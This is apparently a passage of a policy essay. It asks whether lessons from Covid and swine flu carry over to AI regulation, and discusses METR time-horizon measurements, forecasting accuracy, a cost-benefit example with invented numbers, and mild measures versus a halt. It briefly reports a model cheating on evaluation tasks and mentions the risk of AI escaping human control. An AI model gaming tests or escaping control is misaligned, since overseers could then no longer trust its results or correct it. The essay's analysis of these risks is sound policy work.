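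In response to the same attack, Neil Lawrence, the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge, told Times Radio that Britain could be heading for something "potentially as dramatic as Covid" and urged leaders to fix weaknesses at their source. He was talking about national resilience, and he did not cite the Inquiry in the remarks quoted in *Preparedness* (Vighi, 2026). Vighi distrusts the comparison, arguing that talk of preparedness and digital resilience may end up protecting the political and economic system that created the risk.

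## Does the lesson carry over from a virus to AI?

### Growth without a known mechanism

In early 2020, epidemiologists knew why infections were growing and that the growth would continue until people met less often or too few were still susceptible. AI has no comparable law of growth. The belief that its abilities grow exponentially is based on measurements and the assumption that their trend will continue.

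The best-known measurement is METR's time horizon, which Schrittwieser used in his essay. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success changes with the time the task takes people. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model can keep working. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

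The time horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days), according to Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking*. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of about 17 hours in April 2026. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra manage tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now 3.6 months. Schrittwieser used a doubling time of seven months, which implies ninefold growth over the nearly 23 months between Labour's promise of binding rules and the Lords debate of June 2026. A doubling time of 129 days implies more than fortyfold growth over the same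 period.

Time horizon estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift any model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the trend more than this uncertainty does. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

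Very capable models are also hard to measure. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the set METR used until November take people 16 hours or more, so the interval for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success, and that METR endorsed neither figure. Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than two-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was far easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

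A more serious doubt is whether the trend describes real work, because METR's original tasks all had answers that a computer could check. The November update added some tasks that call for judgment, and models did poorly on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on tasks from her research institute, Epoch AI, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

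Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own use of AI. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied, though this covers only a few months, and staff may hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, AI is probably taking over ordinary work more slowly than METR's doubling time suggests. The benchmark is a better guide to some dangers, such as cyberattacks. A hacker can check at once whether a break-in has worked, so cyberattacks are close to the kind of task on which models have improved fastest.

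Forecasters who expected the trend to slow have mostly been wrong so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions in October. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected. They reached 94% by September. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize-class mathematical problem in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

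Cotra (2026) describes a similar experience in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and by early March that already seemed too low to her. Some forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for 2025 and an actual score of 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking.

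None of this explains why the trend exists or when it will end. The closest thing to a mechanism is that AI speeds up its own development, much as each infection causes more infections. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing AI research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the finding properly.

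In *AI Is Not Covid*, Coogan, who presents the technology show TBPN, objects that Covid followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve, not an exponential one. Its growth looked exponential at first, but such a curve flattens as the virus runs out of people to infect. He agrees that AI is growing exponentially now, but expects people to experience it as a series of S-shaped curves, with bottlenecks and "time to adjust". If he is right, governments have more time to act than the Covid comparison suggests.

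Knowing that a growth curve will eventually flatten is little comfort without some idea of when. METR does not fit a logistic curve to its data because it has seen no sign of slowing, and small differences in the early part of such a curve lead to very different ceilings. Britain's first wave ended because people changed their behaviour, partly on government orders, not because the virus ran out of people to infect. Shortages of chips, electricity or money may well slow AI, but a government that relies on them is guessing that they will do so soon enough.

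### From ability to harm

About 1% of the people infected at the start of England's first wave died, usually some weeks later. Anyone who knew how many people had caught the virus by a given day could roughly estimate how many of them would die. There is no similar rate for estimating harm from an AI model's time horizon. A model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, or help the hospital's engineers fix the flaws first. The outcome depends on who has the model, what its developer prevents it from doing and how quickly the engineers work.

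Todd points out that AI's abilities have grown much faster than most forecasters expected but that, as they expected, AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. So nobody can calculate how much harm a month's delay in regulating AI would do, even as roughly as Ferguson's model did for a week in March 2020. This is the biggest gap in the comparison with Covid, and it means that an argument for acting early is incomplete if it rests only on the growth in AI's abilities. The danger could still be large, because an ability could do little damage for years and then a great deal once attackers can use it faster than defenders can respond.

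Most criticism of the Covid comparison is about jobs, because the critics were answering Shumer. Coogan notes that anyone could catch Covid, whereas AI will transform some jobs and barely affect others, such as the surgeon's, because patients will still want a human to operate. This is a good reply to Shumer's career advice, but it has little bearing on safety, because even a surgeon with a secure job depends on the hospital's computers.

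Read's *A.I.'s pandemic moment* treats the pandemic metaphor as the latest turn in a cycle of hype, and predicts that excitement will fade again in late 2026 or early 2027. He suggests deindustrialisation or the internet as better precedents, because both changed society over decades rather than in a single crisis. He too is writing mostly about work, but if AI's harms build up slowly where nobody is measuring them, governments need permanent supervision more than an emergency response. Read gives little reason to rule out a sudden accident as well, beyond observing that people talk about one less than they used to.

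Chilson and Frazier (2026), of the Abundance Institute in the US, say the most about regulation in *Something big is happening in AI*. They argue that opening an essay on AI with a pandemic that killed millions is bound to frighten people, and that frightened voters press legislators to clamp down. They also list what people might lose in a clampdown, including a tool that gives stroke survivors their voices back and the help a father got from Google's Gemini in researching his son's life-threatening condition. Slowing AI would harm some people, whereas nobody lost anything of value when Covid infections fell. However, Chilson and Frazier do not estimate how likely a serious AI accident is, so they consider only the harms of regulation and not the harms it might prevent. The laws they favour, such as a "right to compute" that limits government interference, would not be worth the risk if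 the danger were real.

### When the alarm is false

Eleven years before Covid, the UK acted early against a virus that turned out to be mild. Swine flu, a new strain of influenza, reached Britain in April 2009. In July, planners put the reasonable worst case at 65,000 deaths. That month Andy Burnham, then health secretary, told the Commons there could be more than 100,000 new cases a day by the end of August. Officials cut the worst case to 19,000 deaths in September and to 1,000 in October. Swine flu killed 457 people, less than 1% of the worst case set in July. The response cost about £1.2 billion, much of it for antiviral drugs and vaccines.

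Dame Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic for the four UK governments in 2010 and judged it "proportionate and effective". Ministers who prepared for a worst case of 65,000 deaths did not make a mistake merely because 457 people died, since a worst case is not a forecast. Hine did criticise some decisions, including a vaccine contract without a break clause, which made it hard to stop buying once the threat had shrunk.

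The false alarm may have done further harm that Hine could not have seen in 2010. The book extract in the Covid Inquiry's evidence tentatively links Whitty's caution in January 2020 to the backlash over stockpiled Tamiflu. If that is right, responding early to a mild virus helped delay the response to a deadly one. People who want early action on AI face the same risk, because each warning that comes to nothing makes the next less credible.

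Drawing lessons only from Covid hides these downsides. Governments set up long public inquiries after disasters, and an inquiry into a disaster will nearly always find that earlier action would have helped, because the harm did occur. If one warning in ten proves real, a government that responds to all ten pays for ten responses and benefits from one. That may still be well worth it, but nobody can tell by studying only the warning that proved real. The opposite error is also possible, because when early action prevents a disaster, the warning looks false afterwards.

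At least one alarm about AI was also followed by little apparent harm. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would misuse it. It released the model nine months later, in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The decision to withhold it was easy to reverse. Todd's scoring covers what AI can do and how widely people use it. Someone can be right about how fast AI advances but wrong about how dangerous it is, so the scoring does not settle how common such alarms will be.

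### An example with invented numbers

If a threat has probability *p* of being real, and acting on it causes a loss *C* but averts a loss *A* if the threat is real, then acting reduces losses on average when *p* × *A* is greater than *C*. This is the same as *p* being greater than *C*/*A*.

If acting costs £30 million and would avert a loss of £600 million, it is worthwhile when the probability of that loss is above 30/600, or 5%. A government that puts the probability at 10% should act, for an expected net gain of £30 million (£60 million minus £30 million). Suppose it instead waits a year and learns nothing, and acting still costs £30 million but would now avert only £200 million. The threshold has risen to 15%, so acting is no longer worth the money to a government whose estimate is still 10%.

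Waiting looks better if the government will learn in the meantime whether the threat is real. It would then spend the £30 million only if the threat is real, which it estimates has a one-in-ten chance. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much of the loss the government could still prevent by acting later.

| Loss still avertable after waiting | Expected gain from acting now | Expected gain from waiting to find out |
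|---|---|---|
| £500 million | £30 million | £47 million |
| £330 million | £30 million | £30 million |
| £200 million | £30 million | £17 million |

In mid-March 2020, infections in Britain were doubling every few days, and any measure took more than a week to affect hospital admissions. AI's abilities double in months, so waiting a few weeks should usually do less damage if harm grows roughly in step with ability, but nobody knows whether it does. Waiting is also only useful if ministers learn something from it. They can wait a year and learn nothing if evaluators cannot get usable results from testing a model, or if a developer redacts the findings.

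The example also shows that people who disagree about acting on AI can agree about the danger and differ over *A*, the loss that a measure would avert. At a 10% chance of the destruction of humanity, the low end of the range that Anthropic's chief executive has given, a measure is worth taking if it costs less than a tenth of *A*. Almost any measure would pass that test if it averted the whole loss, but a moratorium that rival countries ignored might avert very little, and it would then fail however great the danger. Many of the peers who opposed a moratorium in January accepted the danger and were in effect disputing *A*.

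### Mild measures or a halt?

Hallett's findings are most convincing on preparation in February 2020 and on milder measures before mid-March. The nearest equivalents for AI are a duty on developers to report dangerous incidents, tests of new models before release, and emergency plans. All three are cheap and easy to undo.

Incident reports could begin to provide the missing evidence on whether AI systems' abilities lead to harm, and a government could repeal the reporting duty if it proved useless. But companies may report as little as they can, and an empty register could give ministers false reassurance, as the health department did in 2020.

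Testing can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone has used it, which is much better than learning about it from an attack. But testing works only if testers have access to the models and the models do not cheat. Compulsory tests would help with access but not with cheating. They would also delay useful products and burden small companies more than large ones.

An emergency plan would settle who can order a developer to withdraw a model, and how hospitals and benefit offices would keep working through a cyberattack. Much of that would be useful even if advanced AI never became dangerous in itself. But planners can prepare for the wrong emergency, as Britain did before Covid, when it planned mainly for influenza.

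Unlike the advice of 16 March 2020, these measures do not reduce the danger directly. Staying away from other people cut infections, but reporting an incident does not make any model safer. Reporting is more like expanding virus testing in February, which would have saved lives only if ministers had acted on the results. Anyone who promises that mild measures now will prevent a halt later has to say what will happen after a bad test result.

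The case for halting the development of more advanced models begins with the risk that a sufficiently capable system could escape human control. There might then be no second chance to respond, and reports and plans would not have removed the danger. If AI is already doubling the pace of its own development, the time to try gentler steps first is also shrinking. "We could stop the labs," Mowshowitz writes, and in one respect that would be easier than a lockdown, because a small number of companies with enormous data centres build the most advanced models, whereas a lockdown needs nearly everyone to cooperate.

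As an early step, though, a halt has several drawbacks. If it costs a hundred times as much as mild measures, it has to avert a hundred times the loss to be worthwhile at the same probability. Its supporters think it would, because they are trying to prevent extinction, but that depends on other countries stopping too. A halt also has no obvious end. Ministers could lift the lockdown as infections fell, but nobody has agreed what evidence would show that developers could safely resume. And a halt is only partly reversible. A government can repeal the law, but it cannot recover the treatments that people went without while it was in force. Chips would also keep improving during the halt, so development might jump ahead when it restarted.

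A government could prepare for a halt without ordering one, by keeping a register of the largest data centres and passing a law that lets ministers suspend a model's training under stated conditions. In March 2020 ministers had to base the lockdown on a public health act from 1984. Such a power would cost little until ministers used it. Companies might reasonably fear that ministers would use it on weak evidence, and the conditions for using it would be hard to write while measurements of the most capable models are as uncertain as METR's.
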